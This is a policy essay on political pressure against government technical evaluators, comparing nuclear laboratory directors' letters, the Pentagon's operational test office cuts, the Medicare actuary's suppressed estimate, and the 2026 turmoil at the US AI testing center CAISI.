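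In July 2010, the laboratory directors told senators that they were comfortable with the policy of refurbishing and reusing old warhead components wherever possible, although ten former directors had expressed concerns about it (Kramer, 2010, *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work*).

The budget then became part of the debate over New START, a treaty with Russia that limits long-range nuclear weapons. In November the administration raised its ten-year spending plan for NNSA from $80 billion to more than $85 billion, and in December the directors welcomed the plan in a letter. On December 16 a group of senators told President Obama that they supported both the treaty and full funding for modernizing the arsenal. He replied four days later, describing the increases (Congressional Record, 2010). The Senate approved the treaty that week.

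A critic can easily read this sequence as a trade, in which the directors expressed doubts, received money and then supported the President's policy. It would have been the second in fifteen years, since the directors supported the test ban in 1995 in return for promises that included laboratory funding.

The timing does not prove that the directors shaped their technical judgment to suit the budget. The April policy allowed them to consider every option for extending a warhead's life, including replacing nuclear components with ones based on tested designs. This met much of Anastasio's and Miller's objection to relying on refurbishment alone. More money can also make an honest director more confident by paying for inspections and experiments that reduce uncertainty. The directors gained money and technical freedom within the same few months, and their public statements do not show how much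 each affected their judgment.

A director's welcome for a larger budget is weak evidence that the budget is large enough, because a director would probably welcome an increase whether or not it was sufficient. Senators deciding on New START could have learned more from what each director would have written if the increase had fallen through. A director's support for the treaty was technical reassurance only if the director would have accepted the treaty without the increase. Otherwise, the support was conditional on the funding, which might have been justified but was something senators needed to know.

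### Who can check the directors

The laboratories' defenders reply that only people who do the work can judge it, and that the rival laboratory and outside reviewers are an effective check on them. The National Academies' review of the margins-and-uncertainties method partly supports this, because it concluded that an outside body could not carry out its own analysis of the laboratories' results. Morse's case is also consistent with the defenders' argument, since he had to return to Los Alamos to run his simulations, and people without access could not settle the dispute that followed.

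The National Academies' 2015 study of peer review counts against the claim that only insiders can judge. Neither the British reviewer who caught Sandia's error nor the nuclear fuel specialist who improved the study of ageing plutonium had worked on weapons systems. They could not have written a director's letter, but each saw something the people doing the work had missed. An evaluator can therefore benefit from outsiders who understand one part of a problem, even if nobody outside can repeat the whole assessment.

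The 2015 study's findings on review by a rival laboratory are mixed. The rival's private reviews, with no funding at stake, should help find technical mistakes, but they do not protect against a bias that both laboratories share. Los Alamos and Livermore compete to design warheads, but both depend on the stewardship budget, and neither gains much by telling Congress that the other has exaggerated the need for that money. In January 2010 their directors made broadly the same complaint about JASON's summary. If the laboratories are also growing more alike, as the National Academies heard, they may share technical errors too.

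Outside reviewers are a better check on shared interests, and JASON was the most important one in these years. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review of the pit estimates, and that he got the requirement through Congress. JASON's scientists had the necessary clearances and no warheads of their own to defend. But they relied heavily on briefings from the laboratories, so they could test the laboratories' reasoning more easily than they could discover something nobody had mentioned to them. NNSA also commissioned both the pit review and the 2009 study.

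JASON has also faced pressure. In 2002 the Defense Department decided to disband the group after an impasse over its membership, according to AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002). JASON survived, but the episode showed that officials could threaten a reviewer's existence because they wanted a say in its membership.

In 2026 NNSA blacked out the whole unclassified summary of JASON's new plutonium study before releasing it to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had requested it. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the group asked whether the agency was suppressing science that weakened its case for making new pits. NNSA had some formal grounds for withholding the summary, which was marked as restricted to the agency and its contractors. Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*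 (2026) reported that the agency published the summary on August 7, about three weeks after the group's complaint, but still withheld the full report. JASON had written that plutonium was ageing slowly but that the country should establish the capability to make pits, so each side could use the summary to support its case.

NNSA handled JASON's 2019 letter better. It sent the letter to the Senate with separate written responses from Los Alamos and Livermore, and noted that the laboratories' views were not necessarily its own. Senators could therefore compare JASON's judgment with the laboratories' responses. In 2010 the public could compare the directors' letters only with JASON's short summary, because the full report, which Miller and NNSA said would put the summary in context, was classified.

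## The Pentagon's test director and the Medicare actuary under pressure

Because the laboratory directors' letters are secret, outsiders cannot easily tell how well the law protects a director whose superiors dislike a finding. Two other federal officials had similar disputes largely in public. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress on whether new weapons work. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary cut the Director's civilian staff by about three quarters. Richard Foster was the chief actuary of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. In 2003 he withheld his cost estimates from Congress after his superior threatened to fire him.

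### The duty to report on weapons tests

Congress created the test director's post in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, as Senator Warren's office (2026) recounts in a letter to the Defense Secretary. The director oversees operational tests, which determine in the field, under realistic combat conditions, whether a weapon is effective and suitable for the typical troops who will use it. The armed services do most of the testing, while the director sets the rules, monitors the tests, and has a right to all the records.

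The Pentagon's test director must report on the year's testing by January 31. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the Director to send the report "concurrently" to the Secretary of Defense, other senior officials and Congress. Because Congress gets its copy straight from the author, this protects against editing better than the rule for the nuclear letters. The armed services may comment on a draft, and their comments go in an appendix. If a service is late, the Director can issue the report without its comments. Congress must also receive an unclassified version.

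The law also appears to protect the test director in other ways. The Director may take views to the Secretary without anyone's approval and must answer Congress's requests for information. The President can dismiss the Director at any time but must tell both houses of Congress why. Since before May 2025, the law has also required that the Director have "sufficient professional staff".

### The order of May 2025

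On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also put all the office's senior executives on leave, ended its contractor support within a week, and placed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

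GAO found that 106 of the office's 126 authorized civilian positions were filled before the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows where the office later regained some positions.

| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
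| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89, so the figure of 126 presumably includes positions outside these units. By either count, the office had far fewer people in January 2026 than before the order.

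The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth had stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that managed the data. An evaluator that relies on a contractor to manage its data can lose access to it if the contract ends.

The office also lost standing. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the armed services, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). More junior staff took over their roles. A general who disagrees with a test report can presumably dismiss it more easily if its author is several ranks below.

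The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation, but the office removed others because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. On August 5, 2025, the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the list had 251 programs. Two days later the office posted a list, dated July 31, that left out 94 of them, according to a later letter from Warren's office.

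The shorter list could also make it easier to bypass the testers. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs in the Pentagon's "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons. Staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid realistic tests. GAO found a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but Defense News noted that it had not confirmed any case of this.

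### The link to Golden Dome

The timing of the order made some officials suspicious. Bertrand's CNN report, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, relied on several unnamed officials, who said that in late April the office had circulated a memo putting Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, on its oversight list. Within days, representatives of Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, the Department of Government Efficiency, asked to meet with the testers. SpaceX, which Musk runs, was competing for work on Golden Dome. Hegseth's order followed within weeks.

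One defense official told CNN that the administration worried about what independent testers might find in Golden Dome. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the cuts appeared "retaliatory". The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". Global Defence Technology's *Test subject* reports that when a senator asked Hegseth about it in June, he answered that the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome". This denial is narrower, because Golden Dome could still have been one concern among several.

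The evidence for retaliation is suggestive but not strong. CNN's sources were anonymous, and any who worked in the office had reason to resent the cuts. Hostility to the office is much older than Golden Dome. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* describes a failed attempt in Congress to abolish the office in the defense bill for fiscal year 1996, and a failed proposal for 2015 to instruct it not to delay programs unnecessarily. Hegseth, who said at the time that he wanted the services to "go faster", may simply have shared the old complaint that testers slow programs down.

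The cuts may have been political pressure even if Golden Dome did not prompt them. If Hegseth cut the office because its findings delayed weapons in general, he was still weakening an evaluator because of what it found. The cuts would not be political pressure if he sincerely believed that the office duplicated other people's work. The internal review might show which reason he had, but Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

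### What Congress did about the cuts

In December 2025 Congress amended the law to require the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's duties. It also authorized the Director to hire research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, and barred the Secretary from shrinking seven testing programs before October 2027 unless he first sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. The Director's yearly report must now assess the command-and-control system for defending the country against missiles, a system that sounds a lot like part of Golden Dome. The notes in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* list all these provisions.

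These are real protections, but Congress did not specify how many people the office should have. The law already contained the word "sufficient" when the Secretary cut the office in 2025, and under the new wording the same Secretary still decides, at least initially, how much money is sufficient. For fiscal year 2027 the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. A minimum number of positions would be a cruder rule and could become outdated, but anyone could see when a Secretary had broken it.

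Congress also gave the office 60 days from the enactment of the 2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. Defense News reported that the office had not done so by May 2026. Understaffing may make such a report harder to produce.

### The office's reports since the cuts

The office (DOT&E) still wrote its next annual report, which it sent to Congress and the Secretary on March 13, 2026 (DOT&E, 2026), about six weeks after the legal deadline. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) runs to more than 300 pages and covers the F-35 fighter, the Columbia-class submarine and dozens of other programs. In his introduction, Quade wrote that the office had "maintained its objectivity and independence" and was supporting the Secretary's strategy for buying weapons faster.

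The report's length is a poor measure of its candor or of how much testing the staff could examine closely. Winslow Wheeler, a former analyst for GAO and for senators of both parties, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost most of their critical force before the 2025 cuts. If he is right, a bland report in 2026 would not show that the cuts were the cause.

On July 30, 2026, Amy Henninger, the new Director, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to people with a military access card. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

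The security concern has some basis, because software can now quickly combine details that are harmless on their own. But the reports had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copied them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, also found that anyone with the direct links could still open many of the files on August 17. POGO argues that the removal broke the law, because one statute requires an unclassified version without distribution controls and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

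Congress, the main audience for the reports, can still read them. But if POGO has read the statutes correctly, Congress also meant the reports for the public, so restricting them is suppression in a way that keeping the nuclear letters secret is not. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions about the office by August 26.

### Foster's estimate of the Medicare drug benefit

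Foster's case involved much more taxpayer money, although much less went to the evaluator. In 2003 Congress was debating whether to add a prescription drug benefit to Medicare. Lawmakers used a cost estimate of $395 billion over ten years, while Foster estimated $524 billion, about a third more, according to McKnight's. President Bush announced a figure of $534 billion in January 2004, after the bill had become law, according to Democracy Now!'s *Medicare Cost Cover-up Not Illegal* (2004).

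Lawmakers had asked Foster for his estimates during the debate. His superior, Thomas Scully, the administrator of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, threatened to fire him if he gave Congress the figures. As a result, the estimate stayed hidden until after Congress had passed the bill, according to *Inquiry Confirms Medicare Chief Threatened Actuary* (Pear, 2004).

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the agency's parent department, investigated and issued a report in July 2004. The report listed eight unanswered requests from lawmakers and said that Scully had blocked Foster's efforts to comply with five of them, according to California Healthline's *CMS Did Not Violate Law by Barring Medicare Cost Estimates*. Scully said he had restrained Foster on only one request.

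The inspector general confirmed the threat but found no evidence of a crime. According to the report, quoted by CBS News, Scully had "the final authority to determine the flow of information to Congress". According to HME News's (2004) summary of the findings, Foster had no legal authority to disclose the estimates on his own. Even Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the committee responsible for Medicare, called Scully's conduct "inappropriate" in his statement *HHS IG Report on Foster and Scully* (2004), though he noted that Scully had broken no law.

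Foster had an unusual protection under the Social Security Act, which lets the administrator dismiss the chief actuary only for cause. That should protect an actuary who reaches an unwelcome estimate, since doing the job properly is not cause for dismissal. It gives less protection to an actuary who sends the estimate to Congress against orders. If Scully had the authority to give the order, he could have cited Foster's disobedience as cause. Foster would then have had to challenge his dismissal while Congress finished voting on the bill.

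### GAO and Scully's salary

GAO considered a different law, in which Congress had barred agencies from using their funds to pay any official who prevents another federal employee from communicating with Congress about the agency's work. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services--Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004) concluded that the department therefore could not lawfully use its funds to pay Scully's salary. GAO thought he should have to return half of it, according to California Healthline's *Former CMS Administrator Tom Scully Should Have To Return Half of Salary*.

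GAO accepted the inspector general's account of the facts, and the two conclusions can both be correct, because an official can lose the right to public pay without committing a crime. GAO's opinion is harder to reconcile with the inspector general's statement that Scully had the final say over what Congress heard, because Congress had in effect made officials forfeit their pay for using that authority.

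Lawyers at the department and at the Justice Department objected that the salary law violated the separation of powers and the President's right to control communications with Congress. GAO replied that the request was limited, that Congress needed the information to legislate, and that no privilege covered it. This fairly narrow answer works for a cost estimate of a pending bill, but an administration could object more strongly if the information concerned military secrets or advice to the President.

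The salary law also worked too slowly to help lawmakers. GAO issued its opinion on September 7, 2004, about nine months after the bill passed, and Scully had left the government the previous December. The department would have had to recover the money from its own former official under a law that its lawyers considered unconstitutional. The prospect of repaying salary and getting bad press might still deter a future administrator, but one who cared a great deal about a law worth hundreds of billions of dollars might accept both.

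### What the nuclear directors share with them

The test director was guaranteed a way to report to Congress but could not protect the staff who gather the evidence. Foster had his estimate and, as far as the investigations show, the staff to produce it, but he had no way of his own to send it to Congress. Sending findings to Congress unaltered every year would have helped Foster but done little for the test office, which could report only what its remaining staff had time to find out.

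The laboratory directors share the test director's weakness, since the law guarantees their letters but not the money for the inspections and experiments on which the letters rely. They also share part of Foster's weakness, because the individual-views clause sets no penalty for an official who silences them. The salary law that GAO applied to Scully would probably not protect them, since it covers interference with federal employees and the directors work for contractors.

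The laboratory directors are in a better position than Foster in one important respect, because the law requires their yearly letter and fallback briefing. An official who ordered a director to keep quiet would be ordering the director to break the law, so refusing could hardly count as misconduct. A legal duty to report is probably a better remedy than a fine imposed nine months later, because Congress hears the finding while it can still use it.

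The laboratories are also much harder to defund than the test office, because they are large institutions that refurbish warheads Presidents and the military want. Hegseth could cut most of the test office without delaying any weapons, and may have hoped to speed some up. A Secretary who cut Los Alamos by three quarters would damage the arsenal as well as the assessment, and the military would object. Like the test office, a government AI evaluator that mainly produces tests and reports lacks this protection.

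The directors are harder to silence because they work for contractors and because there are three of them. Scully had to frighten only one man, while an official who wanted to hide a serious doubt about a warhead would probably have to silence people at several institutions, including reviewers at a rival laboratory.

A laboratory's size does not protect all of its work equally. A Secretary could maintain or even increase the total budget while moving money from inspecting old warheads to designing new ones. The laboratory might not object much, because its staff would keep their jobs and get interesting work. The director would have to report a harmful shortage of inspections, but without those inspections the harm might go unnoticed.

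## American and British AI evaluators in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has weaker legal protection than the laboratory directors, the Pentagon's test director or the Medicare actuary. No law requires it to exist, specifies who must receive its findings or sets conditions for dismissing its head. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors in about three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. Some of this happened publicly, but nearly all the explanations come from unnamed officials.

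### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became head of CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. He held the post for four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Published accounts agree that the White House forced Burns out. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with the company. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times,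 reports that some officials believed Burns lost his job because of this dispute. None of these accounts quotes an official explaining the decision on the record.

It was reasonable to worry that Burns, who had just left Anthropic, might go easy on former colleagues. Giving up equity removes the financial interest but not the friendships. The government could have considered this before hiring him, or kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models. If the real reason was hostility to Anthropic, the White House removed an evaluator because of its quarrel with his former employer.

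Burns was removed before he had time to produce a finding, so the White House could at most have objected to what he might find. The removal may still affect later findings, because his successors know that the White House can end the job within a week. It also gives experienced people at the leading AI companies, who know the models best, a new reason not to apply.

### Testing agreements announced and withdrawn

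Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over from Burns. In May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the administration's AI plan. The Commerce Department said that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

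The department then deleted the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished an executive order on AI.

CAISI seems to have continued testing models, so the main loss was public knowledge of which companies had agreed to the tests. This matters because the agreements are voluntary. A company that has publicly promised access will look bad if it withdraws, but it can abandon an unannounced agreement without anyone outside noticing. National security is a weak reason to hide the companies' names, because an attacker can't learn how to misuse a model from them. The administration may simply have wanted to avoid promising a procedure that its order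 was about to change.

### The June order and the halt on publication

On June 2 Trump signed the order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to a letter later that month from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, the order told three officials to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can attack computer systems (Budd, 2026). The officials were the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

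The three agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when the government could share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI, which had been doing similar tests for years, was not one of the three. The Wall Street Journal reported that a national security memo published the same week also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

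On June 9 the newspaper, again citing unnamed sources, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. Cairncross coordinated cybersecurity policy from the White House. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied on the record that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

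The sources described a contest for control, and none identified a specific finding that the White House wanted to hide. Some administration officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. If they were right, he may have silenced CAISI because it was a rival. The public lost the assessments either way, but a dispute over control is weaker evidence of political pressure than an attempt to hide a result would be.

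Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, on June 26. His office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the effort to secure American computer systems and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His argument was mostly about competition with China. CAISI had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

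Senator Budd belongs to the President's party and his request was modest, but a single senator cannot compel the White House to answer. The Associated Press later reported that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. It may have overlooked Budd's letter, or meant that other members started asking then.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI continued to publish some of its work. The center's page on the website of NIST, its parent agency, lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, so CAISI must have finished the assessment at least a week after the reported halt. Yet on November 8, ABC News carried the Associated Press's statement that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

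The administration may have lifted the halt for a time, made an exception, or applied it only to American models. The same Associated Press article also describes the halt more narrowly, saying that the center stopped publishing reports on "certain AI systems". That would fit a halt on American models only, but one assessment is not enough to show what the rule was.

Treating GLM-5.2 differently would have an innocent explanation. Z.ai released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test, so an American report reveals little that is secret. Tests of unreleased American models depend on agreements with companies that may want some results kept private. But a government also has an interest in publicizing faults in a foreign competitor's product. If CAISI is allowed to publish only on Chinese models, its reports could mislead readers more than silence would, since American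 models would seem safer merely because nobody had published their faults.

### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

The administration's most important decisions about AI models in 2026 were to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in these decisions.

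The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally decided to block Mythos and Fable. By Transformer's account, the outcome depended on who could persuade the President. Those people included his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI itself seems to have tested a model days before the model went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access.

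CAISI's findings on these models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the administration went against them. CAISI might have found Mythos dangerous, in which case the export controls matched its advice, or it might have thought the controls unnecessary. Officials may also have understood the results well but cared more about other things, such as the economy or relations with the company. Still, Transformer's account suggests that the decision would have been much the same if CAISI had not tested the model.

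No law requires officials or companies to listen to CAISI. Unlike the laboratory directors' letters, its findings do not have to reach the President or Congress, so if officials ignore the center, there may be no record of its work outside the administration.

### Fall's departure and the testing framework

A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed in July that Fall was leaving after three months. MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become the center's acting head. There is no public evidence that anyone forced Fall out, although the center could not publish much of its work for most of his tenure.

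By November CAISI still had no permanent leader. Raman, its acting head, can sign reports and manage staff, but he also runs all of NIST. He might hesitate to defend an unwelcome finding about an AI model if a fight with the White House could damage the rest of his agency.

On August 1 the administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what the framework contained, which companies took part, and what law authorized it.

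On September 1 the group sued the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the offices that Cairncross and Kratsios led in federal court in Washington, according to Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In the group's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress, which companies could release products and which customers could use them. He also cites the administration's dispute with Anthropic as a reason not to assume that it would treat companies fairly.

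The plaintiff wrote that account, so it gives one side. The administration called the framework voluntary, and a company could in principle decline. But a company that had watched the Commerce Department block Anthropic's models might not feel free to refuse. Publishing the rules would let outsiders see how much choice the companies had.

The two sides reached an agreement in September. The cyber director's office later wrote to Protect Democracy declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A complete victory for the group would help people judge whether the government was following its own procedure, but it would not restore CAISI's reports, because the group asked for the framework's rules and not for test results.

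### The new name and the White House

The center became CAISSI around the end of September 2026. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), first published under an older heading, had the new wording by September 30. The name does not by itself make the center less independent.

The changes in who directed the center's staff mattered more. On October 12 The Information reported the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters cited a senior Commerce official as saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, around April, when Burns lost his job. If the official was right, the White House was helping to run CAISI well before the halt on publication, with the consent of the Secretary responsible for it. However, a Commerce official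 has reason to present this as Lutnick's choice rather than a defeat.

The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the office. The request may have been a looser version of the plan that The Information described, or a separate arrangement. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

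In early October Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with three other officials, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and none of the four comes from CAISSI.

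Trump also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. Sacks, who had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, sits on the President's technology advisory council, which appears to be the same body. CAISI may contribute, but if the council writes the report alone, the President will hear about the risks from advisers he picked instead of from the people who tested the models.

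### The case for secrecy

The administration has said little publicly to justify the halt, but the June order suggests a reasonable argument. Mythos had shown that a commercial model could carry out cyberattacks. Publishing details of what such a model can break into, or how to get past its safeguards, could help an attacker. The NSA also knows about attack methods and weaknesses that it cannot discuss in an unclassified report, so its secret tests may be more realistic than anything CAISI could publish.

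The danger later looked more serious. By November, patches for software vulnerabilities that AI had identified had caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times. Publishing a new attack method before anyone could repair the affected systems would be irresponsible.

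This is a good argument for withholding some findings, but the reported halt was broader. The order's classified process covers only cyber capabilities, while the instruction to CAISI reportedly covered its model assessments in general. Some results on biological and chemical weapons would also be too dangerous to release. But CAISI could still have said publicly that a model's safeguards had failed without explaining how to defeat them. UK AISI withholds sensitive results and publishes others, so a government can make these distinctions.

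When Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he criticized regulation "used under the guise of national security". In 2026, security became the main justification available for hiding the center's work.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that treating AI safety mainly as a matter of national security favors secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A secret report about an AI system's risks does little to help customers choose one. Resuming CAISI's publications would meet only part of Toh's objection, because its tests already concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical threats.

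### Influence and independence

The decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 give some support to the view that being closer to the White House would help CAISI. Officials around the President made those decisions, and CAISI had little part in the discussion. If its staff had worked nearby, they might have corrected a mistaken claim about a model before the President acted on it. The White House official who explained the October plan gave a similar reason for it, saying that the center's leaders should be closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

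OpenAI publicly asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed the importance of preserving its power with administration officials. Such support complicates the critics' fear that the White House would soften findings to please the technology industry, because it suggests that developers did not expect to benefit from weakening CAISI. It does not prove that CAISI is independent, since developers may have preferred a familiar tester to security officials who could delay their releases.

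Under an informal reporting line, the Commerce Department would remain responsible for the center on paper while White House officials gave instructions by phone or in meetings. If a conclusion became milder between a draft and the final report, Congress would find it hard to learn who had asked for the change, even if everyone involved was honest. A formal transfer would at least identify the responsible official.

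Influence that depends on one patron can also disappear quickly. On November 20 the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026) announced Cairncross's replacement. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials. Under the October plan, three CAISSI officials would have reported partly to Cairncross, who lost his post less than six weeks later. Davies may support the center or care little about it, and no law would stop her from ending the arrangement.

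### Which events were political pressure

The events of 2026 differ both in the form of pressure they resemble and in how well the public record supports them.

| Event | What supports the account | Form of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Burns forced out, April | Several news reports; motive from unnamed officials | Removal, if the White House feared what he might find |
| Agreements notice deleted, May | Visible deletion; instruction from unnamed sources | Closest to suppression, but of an announcement |
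| Executive order, June 2 | Official text | Bypassing on cyber tests |
| Halt on publication, June | Unnamed sources; listed GLM-5.2 assessment points to exceptions | Suppression of public findings |
| Decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | News accounts | Bypassing |
| Fall's departure, July | Official confirmation; no reason given | None established |
| Framework documents withheld | Lawsuit and a report of the official refusal | Secrecy about the rules; no known finding suppressed |
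| Renaming, autumn | Official web pages | None |
| Reports to the White House, October and November | Unnamed officials | None established; editing and suppression become easier |

The halt on publication is the clearest case of suppression in the table. It withheld these assessments from the public, for whom CAISI had partly written them. Other officials could apparently still see them, so the halt was less serious than hiding a finding from a President who is about to act on it. But it kept outside researchers from checking CAISI's methods.

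Whether bypassing CAISI was political pressure is harder to judge. Trump could reasonably choose the NSA for classified cyber tests because of its expertise. Officials may have left CAISI out of the decisions on individual models because they gave it little thought, rather than to avoid its advice. The order and the later decisions count as political pressure only if someone preferred another source because of what CAISI had found or might find.

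No published account describes an official changing a CAISI finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because an informal reporting line would make editing easier to conceal than any other form of pressure. It is still a mistake to say that what the critics fear has already happened.

The center's low budget is not evidence of defunding either. The two common comparisons with Britain differ because they use different American figures. The Associated Press counts only CAISI's yearly $10 million and puts it at about one eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, for an American total of $15 million, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much.

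UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million, so both descriptions are roughly right. The eightfold figure is probably the better guide to the future, because the loan ends after two years. Neither source reports that the administration cut CAISI's funding because of its findings. The loan gave CAISI more to spend in 2026 but did not increase its permanent budget.

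### Why UK AISI could keep reporting

UK AISI has no founding statute either. It is a unit inside a government department and has no direct power to regulate developers. It still got unwelcome findings published in 2026. Developers publish model cards, also called system cards, that describe how a new model behaved in tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, according to Transformer. Neither card listed any found by CAISI.

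This does not prove that CAISI's testers were worse. Transformer says they are widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. CAISI may also have reported problems that were left out of the published cards. But UK AISI has more than three times the staff, so it can search for more kinds of failure.

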